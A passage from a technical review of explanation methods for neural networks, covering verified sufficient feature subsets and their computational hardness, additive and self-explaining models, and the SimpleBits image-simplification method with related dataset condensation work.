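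De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, propose reporting these unresolved features separately and letting them vary in later queries. In one of their examples, which has nine features, the verifier finds a counterexample for feature 6 and runs out of time on 7 and 9. The usual method returns {6, 7, 9} without showing which features are unresolved. When 7 is allowed to keep varying, the verifier also finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. Their method then returns {6, 8, 9} as features that can affect the label and lists 7 as unresolved.

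They tested the idea on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units. They say subset-minimal results had previously been hard to obtain for networks with more than tens of such units, or for inputs with many features. With a radius of 0.25, the usual method kept too much of one image to be informative. The pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of it and pointed to a recognisable change into another digit. However, the guarantee holds only if the unresolved pixels stay fixed too, so the pixels with counterexamples are not a sufficient subset by themselves.

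Their program also saves time by testing groups of features together and by reusing case splits from earlier queries. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, instead reuse conflicts, which are combinations of unit states, such as one unit active and another inactive, that a verifier has proved cannot occur in a counterexample. A conflict remains valid for any later query that covers a smaller range of inputs. The range narrows when the search fails to free a group of features and fixes some of them again, but not when it succeeds and moves on to free others.

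Conflict reuse cut the average time to check the safety of a spacecraft docking controller from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. It helped much less with finding sufficient subsets. On a traffic-sign classifier, only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the search could reuse. For those 70, reuse reduced the average subset from 848.5 to 844.2 features within the same time limit, although the search usually reached small subsets sooner.

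### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Even with a faster verifier, there are exponentially many subsets to choose from. Macdonald and colleagues analysed this problem for classifiers with binary inputs and outputs. They asked whether some set of at most k inputs preserves the output with probability at least δ when the other inputs are random, and report that this question is NP^PP-complete for any ½ ≤ δ < 1.

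A problem belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. Checking a proposed subset of inputs is hard because it depends on how many fillings of the other inputs preserve the output, and 50 free inputs have about 10¹⁵ fillings. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether most such cases have some property. An NP^PP-complete problem is as hard as any problem that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a solver for PP problems. Computer scientists believe that NP^PP-complete problems are much harder than those in NP.

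Searching for a set remains hard even when random sampling makes it easier to check one. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) relaxed the problem so that an algorithm only has to distinguish sets that preserve the output with probability at least δ from sets clearly below that level, which sampling can usually do. They proved that the limit on fast approximation described in the first section still applies unless P = NP.

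Keeping all d inputs of a classifier gives a set at most d times as large as necessary. The theorem rules out any guarantee of coming within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, however small the positive number α is. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. If a fast algorithm could always solve this problem, P would equal NP. Macdonald and colleagues build a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every input in a long additional row is 1. The original input is all ones, so the row guarantees an output of 1 whether or not the formula has a solution.

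If the formula has a solution, a small set is enough, one that fixes the variables the solution sets to 1 and leaves the others random. The classifier represents each variable by several inputs and counts it as 1 only if all of them are 1, so the variables left random are almost always 0. If the formula has no solution, only the row can make the classifier output 1, so a sufficient set has to include almost all of the row.

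For a formula with ten variables and δ = 0.9, seven inputs per variable are enough, so a solvable formula has a sufficient set of at most 70 inputs. If the row has 1,000,001 inputs, every sufficient set for an unsolvable formula has more than a million. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 10,000 of the smallest set would return at most 700,000 inputs for a solvable formula and more than a million for an unsolvable one, so the size of its set would show whether the formula had a solution. Making the row longer rules out larger factors in the same way.

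Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved a similar result for the strict criterion. Finding the smallest strictly sufficient set for a ReLU network is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that is probably also much harder than NP. The problem has two layers because it requires searching for a small set and checking that every way of filling in the other features preserves the label. Finding a subset-minimal set takes only one verifier query per feature, though each query can be very slow.

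Finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes the prediction can be hard even for simple models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of model in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. A fast algorithm can find this set for a single linear classifier, but the problem is NP-complete for a single decision tree and intractable for a vote between just two linear classifiers.

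### Additive models make the proofs cheaper

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a constant, and the model predicts the positive class if the score is at least zero. Because the features don't interact, a verifier can compute separately how far each one could lower the score.

Suppose the score is 3 and freeing each of four features can lower it by at most 2.8, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. If the first feature is fixed, the other three can lower the score by at most 2.7, so the first feature alone guarantees the prediction. A search that freed the first feature first could not free any of the others, since even 2.8 + 0.8 is more than 3. It would return the other three features, which are a subset-minimal set, even though the first feature is enough by itself.

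Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use this structure to find the smallest set. They narrow the bounds on each feature's drop until they can rank the features, then search for the fewest top-ranked features that guarantee the prediction. Each step of the search halves the range of possible sizes, so it takes few queries. They compared the method with the usual search, which went through the features either in a fixed order or in an order based on how sensitive the network was to each one.

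| | Smallest set | Usual search, fixed order | Usual search, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer: features kept | 4.00 | 16.58 | 16.27 |
| Breast cancer: seconds | 36 | 635 | 637 |
| Credit: features kept | 3.76 | 12.42 | 3.82 |
| Credit: seconds | 133 | 474 | 408 |
| Home-equity loans: features kept | 5.59 | 15.60 | 9.45 |
| Home-equity loans: seconds | 318 | 146 | 250 |

On the credit data, a good order helped the usual search find subsets close to the smallest possible size, but on the breast cancer data it hardly helped. The new method was slower only on the loan data.

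In the same experiments, the researchers also tried replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The search then took only five to seven seconds and returned smaller sets, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of these sets on the credit data and 25% on the loan data. The samples had missed narrow dips in the features' contributions that could change the label.

The method depends on the components being small. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that the problem remains hard in the worst case for neural additive models with continuous inputs. The problem becomes easy if each feature can take only a few listed values, because a program can then evaluate each component on every value.

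Additive models also leave out interactions, such as when income matters only in relation to debt. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing each component even a small, fixed number of features makes the problem as hard as it is for general networks. They describe two workarounds. If the interactions form small separate groups, the method can treat each group as one component and still find the smallest set. Otherwise, it can use a stronger criterion that lets a shared feature take different values in different components.

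In one example, one component contributes −2 when x₂ is 0 and 3 when x₂ is 1, while another contributes 3 when x₂ is 0 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can vary without changing the prediction. The stronger criterion also requires the prediction to hold in the impossible case where both components contribute −2, so it keeps x₂. Sets that meet this criterion are always sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

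With small separate groups, the method found smaller sets on average than the usual search on all nine tabular datasets. On the loan data, it kept 21% of the features and took 12 minutes, while the usual search kept 55% to 62% and took about 50 minutes. With the stronger criterion, the method's sets were the smallest on average on only four of the nine datasets.

### Networks that output their own subset

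Bassan, Eliav and Gur's self-explaining networks output a subset with each prediction, so the search isn't needed. Each network scores every feature between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, a second pass keeps those features and changes the rest.

After training, producing a subset on ImageNet took about 0.0001 seconds with a ResNet-50, compared with 262 seconds for the confidence-threshold search on an ordinary network. But each training step takes about twice as long as usual, or more if the second pass includes a search for harmful changes.

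The researchers tested these subsets with an attack that searches for changes to the free pixels that alter the prediction, but they did not prove that no such changes exist. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a verifier's proof because a better attack might have succeeded.

The size of the subsets depended heavily on how the rest of the input was changed. On MNIST digits, the average subset covered 1.42% of the image when an attack could change the other pixels by up to 0.12, 0.65% when the other pixels were random, and 23.69% when they were all zero. On film reviews, the subsets contained 29% of the words when a mask token replaced the rest and 50% when random words did.

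### Models that can only be queried

A verifier needs access to the network's parameters. If researchers can only submit inputs and read the answers, they can estimate how often a set preserves the label but can't prove that it always will.

*MiSS* works this way on three-dimensional point clouds. It divides an object into 16 or 40 regions, keeps some and replaces the others with similar-sized patches from training objects, so the result remains a plausible shape. It keeps sampling replacements until a statistical bound places the probability of preserving the label above or below the threshold τ, or until it reaches a sample limit. After finding a sufficient set, it looks only for smaller ones. After rejecting a set, it rules out all its subsets.

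That last shortcut assumes that keeping more regions never makes the label more likely to change. This is always true under the strict criterion but can be false under a probabilistic one. For example, the classifier f = (NOT x₁) OR x₃ outputs 1 when x₁ and x₃ are both 1. If both inputs are random, the output is 1 with probability 0.75, but fixing x₁ at 1 lowers this to 0.5. In such cases *MiSS* could discard a small set that would have met the threshold, so it is no longer guaranteed to find the smallest one.

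On ModelNet40, a collection of 40 kinds of object, the sets found by *MiSS* preserved the label of a PointMLP network in 87% of random replacements, compared with 66% for the best of four rule-based methods. A full search took 39 seconds on average, and stopping at the first sufficient set took 23 seconds with almost the same result. On a second dataset, ShapeNet, *MiSS* scored 95% and the other methods scored 93% to 95%.

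### Whether the strict criterion keeps too much

A common objection is that the strict criterion requires the label to stay the same even on inputs that would never occur. If every free pixel can take any brightness, the free pixels around a handwritten 1 could turn it into an 8, so the search has to keep much of the blank background. In a loan application, the search may have to keep the applicant's age only because the model gives odd predictions for a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The traffic-sign sets of more than 840 features came from a search in which free features could take any value.

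But the search can also make sets larger than the criterion requires. The traffic-sign search kept features whenever the verifier timed out. On the loan data, the usual search kept more than twice as many features as necessary under the same criterion, radius and verifier. Timeouts or a poor order of removal could explain the excess. Researchers would need to know the size of the smallest set before attributing large sets to unrealistic inputs, and nobody can compute that size for most networks.

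Restricting changes to a radius makes the subsets smaller, but they then show which pixels had to stay exactly as they were, and little about whether the network could keep its prediction without the others. The MNIST subsets that covered 1.42% of the image contained about 11 pixels, but the attack could change the other pixels by only 0.12, so white strokes stayed nearly white and the rest of the digit remained visible. If no change within the radius alters the prediction, the smallest subset is empty, and Wu and colleagues advise choosing a larger radius. A radius also allows unrealistic inputs, such as images with faint noise that no camera would produce, and excludes ordinary changes such as a different background.

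Realistic replacements, like the patches in *MiSS*, address the objection more directly, but they allow rare failures. Wu and colleagues give an example where such failures could do harm. A skin-disease classifier may appear to depend only on the lesion, yet give different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions and different skin tones. If few of the sampled replacements change the skin tone, a probabilistic test could accept the lesion alone as sufficient. A strict test would reject it if the allowed changes included the other skin tones, which are realistic inputs.

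## Simplifying images while a classifier learns from them

The methods described so far all keep part of the original input, such as words, pixels or wavelet coefficients, and hide the rest. SimpleBits, which Schirrmeister and colleagues introduced in *When Less Is More*, creates a new image. A dog's fur might become a flat brown patch whose colour matches no pixel in the photograph. SimpleBits measures the new image's size by the number of bits needed to store it.

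The researchers first applied the method during training, simplifying the images and testing whether a classifier could still learn its task from them.

### Bits per dimension

A generative model learns from a collection of images which images are likely, and some generative models can compute a probability p(x) for any image x. An ideal code uses short messages for likely images and long ones for unlikely images, spending −log₂ p bits on an image with probability p. A probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Dividing by d, the number of values in the image, gives the bits per dimension:

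bpd(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Without compression, the image takes 8 bits per dimension, or 24,576 bits. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow, the generative model that SimpleBits uses, needed an average of 3.35 bits per dimension, or about 10,300 bits per image.

Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, built the model from steps that can also run backwards. Together, the steps turn an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training pushes these lists towards a Gaussian distribution, whose density is easy to compute. The log-density of the image is then

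log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The second term corrects for how much Glow stretches the space around x. If Glow spreads the images near x over twice as much space near z, the density at x is twice the density at z. Correcting for the gaps between brightness levels then turns the density at x into a probability.

Schirrmeister and colleagues used the same Glow network in all their experiments. It was trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied image dataset.

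### Why simple images get short codes

Researchers first noticed the link between simplicity and code length as a problem in detecting unusual images. They had hoped to identify these images by their low probability under a generative model. But models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, than to images from CIFAR-10.

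Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found the same pattern across a dozen datasets. The models assigned the highest probabilities to images of a single colour, followed by characters, digits and clothing on plain backgrounds, and the lowest to random noise. When the researchers averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour, the probability rose. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-probability and its compressed file size was stronger than −0.9.

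Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, traced the effect to smoothness at small scales. In almost any photograph, most pixels are close to the average of their neighbours, and a model trained on photographs learns to expect this. A score based only on the difference between each pixel and the average of the 3 × 3 block around it had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's scores. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the images in the same order.)

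They also mixed pairs of images, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one image and its phase, or position, from the other. The mixtures looked much more like the images that supplied the phases, but Glow's scores followed the images that supplied the strengths. Bits per dimension therefore mostly measures how much fine detail an image contains and depends little on what the image shows.

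### Rankings by other generative models

The simplicity that SimpleBits aims for seems not to be peculiar to Glow, since other models rank images similarly. The same 2020 study found rank correlations above 0.96 between Glow networks trained on different collections of natural images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) compared networks of different designs on the CIFAR-10 test images. The rankings from a diffusion model and from PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, had a correlation of 0.89. The PixelCNN++ ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size.

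Agreement was weaker for I-JEPA, a network that learns image features without generating images. Its correlation with the diffusion model was 0.46. DINOv2, another feature-learning network, showed almost no correlation with the diffusion model or PixelCNN++. Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures to DINOv2's input size. On ImageNet photographs, the rankings from DINOv2 and the other two large networks all agreed with one another about equally, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.57.

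Glow's ranking of test images depends little on its training images. When Lu and colleagues trained it on a single complex image, its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the ranking from full training. The correlation was 0.48 for an untrained Glow network, so part of the ranking comes from the network's design.

Minimising bits therefore pushes every image towards a smooth, cartoon-like picture, whatever the task. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest probability density. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. A smooth, cartoon-like picture from SimpleBits is weak evidence that a classifier can do without texture, because the size measure favours such pictures anyway. Checking how accurate the classifier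 remains gives stronger evidence.

### Judging the simplifier on the original images

SimpleBits trains two networks together. One is the classifier, and the other is a simplifier, which takes an image and outputs a changed version of it. Each batch of training images goes through four steps:

1. The simplifier redraws the images.
2. The classifier f takes one training step on the redrawn images and their correct labels, which turns it into a slightly different classifier f′.
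3. The program measures the loss of f′ on the original images.
4. The program adjusts the simplifier to lower both this loss and the bits in the redrawn images.

The fourth step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the simplifier's parameters. The program can compute this gradient because the classifier's update can be differentiated. The program calculates how a small change to a redrawn pixel would have changed the classifier's parameters, and how that would have changed the loss on the original images.

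With x for the original images, x′ for the redrawn ones, y for the labels and ℓ for the classification loss, the simplifier minimises

ℓ(f′(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), y) + ℓ(f′(x′), y) − λ log p(x′)

The first term, the classifier's loss on the original images, is needed to prevent an extreme form of label leakage. If the program measured the loss only on redrawn images, the simplifier could turn every dog into the same brown square and every ship into the same blue one. These squares would take very few bits and the classifier would label them all correctly, but it would learn nothing about real dogs or ships, so its loss on the originals would be high.

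The second and third terms made training more stable. They could encourage the same collapse, but the first term had ten times their weight, partly because its gradients were much smaller. The program also applied the bit penalty only to images that f′ already classified well, meaning those with a loss of at most 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of at least about 0.90 for the correct label.

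### Planted distractors

To check whether the simplifier removes the right things, Schirrmeister and colleagues built four datasets with a known irrelevant part.

| Training images | Label to learn | What happened to the irrelevant part |
|---|---|---|
| A handwritten digit beside an item of clothing | Digit | The clothing disappeared |
| A digit with random noise added | Digit | No noise remained visible |
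| A digit blended with a CIFAR-10 photograph | Digit | Slight traces of colour remained |
| A CIFAR-10 photograph under horizontal or vertical stripes | Direction of the stripes | The photograph disappeared, along with most of the stripes |

In the first dataset, the digit was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the simplifier could not succeed by always erasing the same half. In the last dataset, the simplifier kept only the tips of the vertical stripes. A mark that appears in only one of two classes is enough to separate them, since an image without it must belong to the other class.

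These results show that the classification loss protected the relevant part of the image while the bit penalty removed other things. But they come from example pictures, and the tests were fairly easy in one respect. Noise, photographs and clothing all take more bits than digits, so the simplifier saved the most bits by removing what it was supposed to remove. A harder test would use a plain shape as the distractor and make the label depend on fine texture.

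### Fewer bits and lower accuracy

Nobody knows in advance which information in an ordinary photograph is irrelevant, so Schirrmeister and colleagues varied λ on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. At λ = 0 the classifier trains as usual, and if λ is large enough, every image turns black and training fails. The researchers also trained new classifiers from scratch on the redrawn images and tested them on the originals. This test is stricter than the retraining experiment by Carter and colleagues, whose main result came from networks tested on reduced images.

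Accuracy fell as the number of bits fell, more sharply on complex datasets such as CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 images may contain little redundant information, or that their irrelevant variation may help a classifier generalise, much as randomly shifted copies of training images do.

The most simplified CIFAR-10 images kept colour only in some cases, such as green on frogs and blue sky behind planes. Some of the surviving features may be shortcuts. Redrawn ships often had a bright top half and a dark bottom half, and the classifier also labelled some other images with this pattern as ships. Schirrmeister and colleagues present such features as leads that researchers would still have to test on normally trained classifiers.

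They compared SimpleBits with three simpler ways of removing information:

- blurring the images by different amounts;
- compressing them as JPEG files at different quality levels;
- training a simplifier to reduce bits while keeping the mean squared difference from the original pixels small.

At the same number of bits, all three methods left the classifier less accurate than SimpleBits did. The third comparison is the most informative because it also uses a trained simplifier with the same bit penalty, and differs only in what the simplifier has to preserve. Mean squared error penalizes a change to the sky as much as an equal change to the bird in front of it. The comparison with JPEG is less fair, since the bits were measured with Glow and JPEG was designed for a different code. The redrawn images also took up less space as PNG files, so the saving was not specific to Glow.

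### Condensing a dataset into a few images

A simplified training set still contains as many images as the original. *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) instead replaced thousands of real images with a few synthetic ones per class.

A training step moves a network's parameters in the direction set by the gradient, so if a synthetic image and a batch of real images produce gradients that point the same way, a step on either should change the network similarly. The method starts with a randomly initialised network and random synthetic images. For each class, it computes the gradient of the average loss on a batch of real images and on the synthetic images, then adjusts the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer. It then trains the network briefly on the synthetic images and matches the gradients again, so that they agree at several stages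 of training. It starts again with a new random network, 1,000 times in all, so that the images work for more than one starting point.

To compare two gradients A and B, the method uses the cosine distance:

1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

This distance is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For A = (3, 4), the distance to (6, 8) is 0, because only the length differs, and the distance to (4, −3) is 1. Zhao and colleagues compute it separately for the parameters feeding each unit, then add up the results within and across layers. This worked better than joining all the parameters into one long list. They match gradients one class at a time because this takes less memory and the average gradient of one class is easier to match with a few images than that of several.

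The table gives test accuracy on real images for networks trained only on the synthetic ones.

| Dataset | 1 image per class | 10 per class | 50 per class | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.5% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 93.5% |
| SVHN | 31.2% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% | 84.8% |

For comparison, training on one random real image per class gave 64.9% on MNIST and 14.4% on CIFAR-10.

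Schirrmeister and colleagues added their bit penalty to the matching loss, so the synthetic images had to be simple as well as few. The images became visibly smoother and used far fewer bits, while accuracy stayed almost the same. They conclude that a classifier does not need the fine patterns in ordinary condensed images to reach the same accuracy. That accuracy is low on harder datasets, however. With one image per class, a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong about 70% of the time, with or without simplification.

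Condensed images may hold only easily learned patterns and so have little useful fine detail to lose, which may also explain why simplification did so little harm here and so much more when the training set kept all its images. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied four condensation methods, including gradient matching, and found that condensed images mostly capture what a network learns early in training. When they trained a network on real CIFAR-10 images for 300 steps, its accuracy on condensed images stopped improving after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test images was still rising. The predictions of networks trained on condensed images were also closer to those of networks stopped early than to those of equally accurate networks trained on a small random subset.

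Condensed images are also a poor substitute for real ones in other settings. When Yang and colleagues added 2 to 50 real images per class to ten condensed ones, the resulting classifier was sometimes less accurate than one trained on the condensed images alone.

### Chest radiographs and a sequence of digit tasks

A condensed dataset is small enough for a person to view in full. Schirrmeister and colleagues condensed and simplified a collection of chest radiographs for two tasks, detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and predicting the patient's gender. The images for the two classes looked almost the same, so the researchers overlaid them in different colours to show the differences. The effusion image had a larger white region at the bottom of the lung, and the image for female patients had slightly smaller lungs. Both differences match what radiologists already knew.

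These results suggest that the method can recover real medical signs, but both signs are large and smooth, which is the kind of feature the bit penalty favours. Simplification could have removed a small mark that also helped to predict the label, so finding a plausible sign does not rule out unwanted cues in the original images.

The second application was continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. Following Zhao and colleagues, the researchers trained a network on SVHN, then on MNIST, and finally on USPS, a dataset of digits from American mail. During the later stages, the network also trained on condensed images from the earlier datasets. With ordinary condensed images, its final accuracy averaged 95.4% across the three datasets, or 96.0% with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions.

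Simplified images with about a ninth as many bits per dimension gave similar accuracy. Accuracy was far lower without any condensed images, so the network needed them to remember the earlier tasks, but it did not need most of their bits. All three tasks involve recognising digits, though, and fine detail may matter more for photographs.

### Learning a task and using what was learned

These experiments measure the information a classifier needs to learn a task, which can differ from the information a finished classifier uses. Suppose every training photograph of a boat shows a plain white sail and finely patterned water. A classifier could learn to recognise boats from either. The simplifier would probably keep the sail, which takes fewer bits, and a classifier trained on the redrawn images would learn to recognise boats by their sails. A classifier trained on the original photographs might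 rely on the water instead. The redrawn images would show that the water was unnecessary for learning the task, but they would be misleading about which features the second classifier uses.

A network can also need more information to learn a task than to keep a prediction once trained. Carter and colleagues found that 5% of a CIFAR-10 image's pixels was enough for a trained network to keep its prediction, yet new networks trained on such pixels did badly on full images. With SimpleBits, accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell as the training images became simpler. A trained network has already learned what dogs and ships look like, so a few cues may be enough to produce the right label, while a network still in training has to learn this from the images.

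Results from simplified training sets therefore apply to a task and a way of learning it. Schirrmeister and colleagues had to design a different loss to explain an individual prediction by a trained classifier.

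## Comparing gradients to simplify an image for a trained classifier

To explain a single prediction by a trained classifier, SimpleBits searches for a simple image that the classifier processes like the original. Two images can produce the same output in different ways, so Schirrmeister and colleagues compare gradients as well as outputs. They weaken the trained network slightly, so that its prediction for the original image becomes less certain, and calculate which parameters would have to grow back to restore the prediction. They then search for a simple image that would make the same parameters grow back.

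### Forgetting and restoring a prediction

To imitate forgetting, the method multiplies every parameter by a factor s below 1. With a factor of 0.8, a parameter of 2 becomes 1.6. This has the same effect as weight decay, a common training technique that pulls parameters towards zero. Schirrmeister and colleagues reason that a network with parameters closer to zero retains less of what it learned.

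Let f be the full network, f_s the shrunken one, x the original image and x′ the simplified image. Each step of the search goes through the following calculations:

1. Choose the factors s and build f_s.
2. Run both networks on both images, which gives the four outputs f(x), f(x′), f_s(x) and f_s(x′).
3. Calculate KL(f(x) ‖ f_s(x)), the divergence that shrinking causes on the original image, and its gradient A with respect to the factors.
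4. Calculate KL(f(x) ‖ f_s(x′)), which uses the simplified image in the shrunken network, and its gradient B with respect to the same factors.
5. Keep only the factors whose entries in A are negative, and calculate the cosine distance between A and B in each layer. This gives the gradient loss, L_grad.
6. Calculate the prediction-difference loss, L_pred = KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + KL(f_s(x) ‖ f_s(x′)).
7. Calculate the encoding length of the simplified image, L_sim = −log p(x′), with the generative model Glow.
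8. Add them up: L_grad + L_pred + λ · L_sim.

The search changes x′ to lower this total and leaves the classifier's parameters alone.

A negative entry in A belongs to a parameter that would help restore the original prediction if it grew back. Step 5 ignores positive entries, which belong to parameters that would move the output further from that prediction. Zhao and colleagues used the same cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the gradients, to condense datasets. Calculating it separately for each layer prevents a layer with large gradients from dominating the comparison.

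The comparison would not work without the shrinking. If every factor were 1, the two networks would be identical and the divergence in step 3 would be zero. Because zero is the lowest possible divergence, every entry of A would also be zero, and there would be no direction to compare.

### What the gradient term adds

A classifier with two inputs and two weights is small enough to work through by hand. It calculates the score 2x₁ + x₂ and converts it into a probability:

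probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The original input is (1, 1), with a score of 3 and a probability of 0.953. With both factors at 0.8, the score falls to 2.4 and the probability to 0.917. For this classifier, the gradient entry for each factor is

(q − p) · wᵢ · xᵢ

Here p is the full network's probability on the original input, q is the shrunken network's probability on the input being tested, and wᵢ is the weight. For the original input, q − p is −0.036, so the entries are about −0.071 and −0.036, and both count because they are negative.

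| | Original (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.2, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, full network | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| Probability, shrunken network | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.947 |
| Gradient entries | (−0.071, −0.036) | (−0.107, 0) | (0, −0.107) | (−0.014, −0.007) |
| Prediction-difference loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Gradient distance | 0 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0 |

The inputs (1.5, 0) and (0, 3) match the original's output exactly in both networks, so their prediction-difference loss is the same. The gradient distance is smaller for (1.5, 0) because its whole score comes through the first weight, as did two thirds of the original's score, while none of the score for (0, 3) does. The method also needs the prediction-difference loss because, as the last column shows, making both inputs 20% larger leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged but makes the classifier too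 confident.

In this example, only the original input brings both losses to zero, because matching the direction fixes the ratio between the two inputs and matching the probability fixes their size. Any simplification therefore introduces some mismatch in exchange for a shorter encoding, and λ controls how much.

Because the comparison uses only negative gradient entries, both losses can be practically zero for an image that leaves out the evidence against the label, as long as the supporting evidence is weaker too. Suppose the classifier has a third input with a weight of −1, and the original is (1, 1, 0.5), with a score of 2.5. The third input counts against the label, so its gradient entry is positive and the comparison leaves it out. The input (0.83, 0.83, 0) has no evidence against the label and weaker evidence for it, but its score is also about 2.5 and both of its losses are practically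 zero.

### How the search runs

Schirrmeister and colleagues draw the factors at random between 0.8 and 0.95. In this range, the shrunken network usually gave predictions similar to the full network's, but spread more evenly over the classes. Much smaller factors could destroy the prediction, because the effect builds up from layer to layer. In a plain ReLU network with ten layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by 0.95 multiplies the final scores by about 0.60, and multiplying every weight by 0.8 multiplies them by about 0.11. (Shortcuts around the layers, which many image classifiers have, soften this effect.)

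The search uses gradient descent to adjust z, Glow's list of numbers for the simplified image, rather than changing the pixels directly. Glow then converts z back into an image. Schirrmeister and colleagues found this beneficial but give no figures. One plausible reason is that changing one number in z usually alters many pixels together. A search over separate pixels can more easily produce the kind of artificial patterns that unconstrained masks create.

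They also apply the gradient and prediction losses to mixtures of the original and simplified images. At each step, the program draws a number α between 0 and 1 and calculates

z_mix = α · z_simplified + (1 − α) · z_original

If one entry is 2.0 for the original image and 0.4 for the simplified image, it is 1.6 in the mixture at α = 0.25. Glow turns the mixed list into an image, which replaces x′ in every step except calculating the encoding length.

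The mixtures help the search correct mistakes. If it has already erased a dog's ear, the gradient at the earless image may not show that restoring the ear would help. A mixture still contains part of the ear, so the loss can show that more of it is useful. However, the search rarely tests the simplified image alone, and half of the mixtures are closer to the original than to the simplified image, so a low average loss is weaker evidence about the final image than it seems.

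### Misclassified photographs

Schirrmeister and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10 photographs that their classifier had labelled incorrectly. The simplified image is supposed to preserve the wrong prediction, so whatever remains in it may explain the mistake. In six examples, they used the simplified image to guess the cause and then edited the original photograph to remove it. The edits removed:

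- black dots;
- the top of a tree;
- fine texture;
- a circle;
- colour, in two of the six photographs.

After these edits, the classifier gave all six photographs the right label. The researchers suggest that others could also use simplified images to form hypotheses and then test them on real data.

The researchers also placed simplified images next to heatmaps from two other explanation methods, which coloured evidence for the predicted class red and evidence against it blue. They concluded that SimpleBits reveals more. A simplified image can show things that a heatmap can't. If a heatmap marks a patch of blue fur, the reader doesn't know whether the colour, texture or outline mattered, whereas a simplified image might keep the blue and lose the texture. But the researchers made this comparison by eye, and they had developed SimpleBits themselves.

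### How strong the evidence is

The edits are the best evidence because they show how the classifier responds to altered versions of the original photographs. When removing a circle restores the right label, the circle evidently contributed to the mistake in that photograph. Restoring the one right label out of ten is also harder than changing the wrong label to any other.

Schirrmeister and colleagues report six selected successes but don't say how many edits failed, so the success rate is unknown. They also didn't compare these edits with equally large edits unrelated to the simplified image. Many misclassified photographs probably lie close to the boundary between two classes, where many kinds of change could flip the label, and removing all the colour is a large change. People might also have spotted the black dots in the original photograph without help. A fairer test would give some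 people the photograph alone, others a heatmap and others the simplified image, and count how often each group's first edit worked.

The researchers also published uncurated sets of simplified images, for both correct and incorrect predictions, so readers can see what the method typically produces. But they give no score for how closely the classifier's outputs on these images match its outputs on the originals, and no results with any part of the loss removed. Readers can't tell from the images whether the gradient term matters, because searches with only the prediction-difference loss and the bit penalty might produce much the same ones.

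Glow encodes smooth images in fewer bits, which makes the simplified images even harder to interpret. The features that survive the bit penalty are more informative than those that disappear. Fine texture and small dots take many bits to encode, so if they remain in the simplified image, the other losses probably preserved them. A plain blue background takes few bits and might remain whether or not the classifier used it.

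Matching gradients also don't prove that the classifier made both predictions for the same reason. In a convolutional network, a filter's gradient is the sum of contributions from all positions in the image, so an ear in the top left corner and the same ear in the bottom right can produce almost the same gradient. A filter may also respond to several different things. If it responds to both wheels and round eyes, the gradient from a picture of either could make the same parameters grow back.

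### Matching activations

Other researchers compare a network's activations, the numbers that its units output while it processes an image. Activations are closely related to the gradients in SimpleBits. For a weight w that connects one unit to the next, the entry for its factor is

w · a · δ

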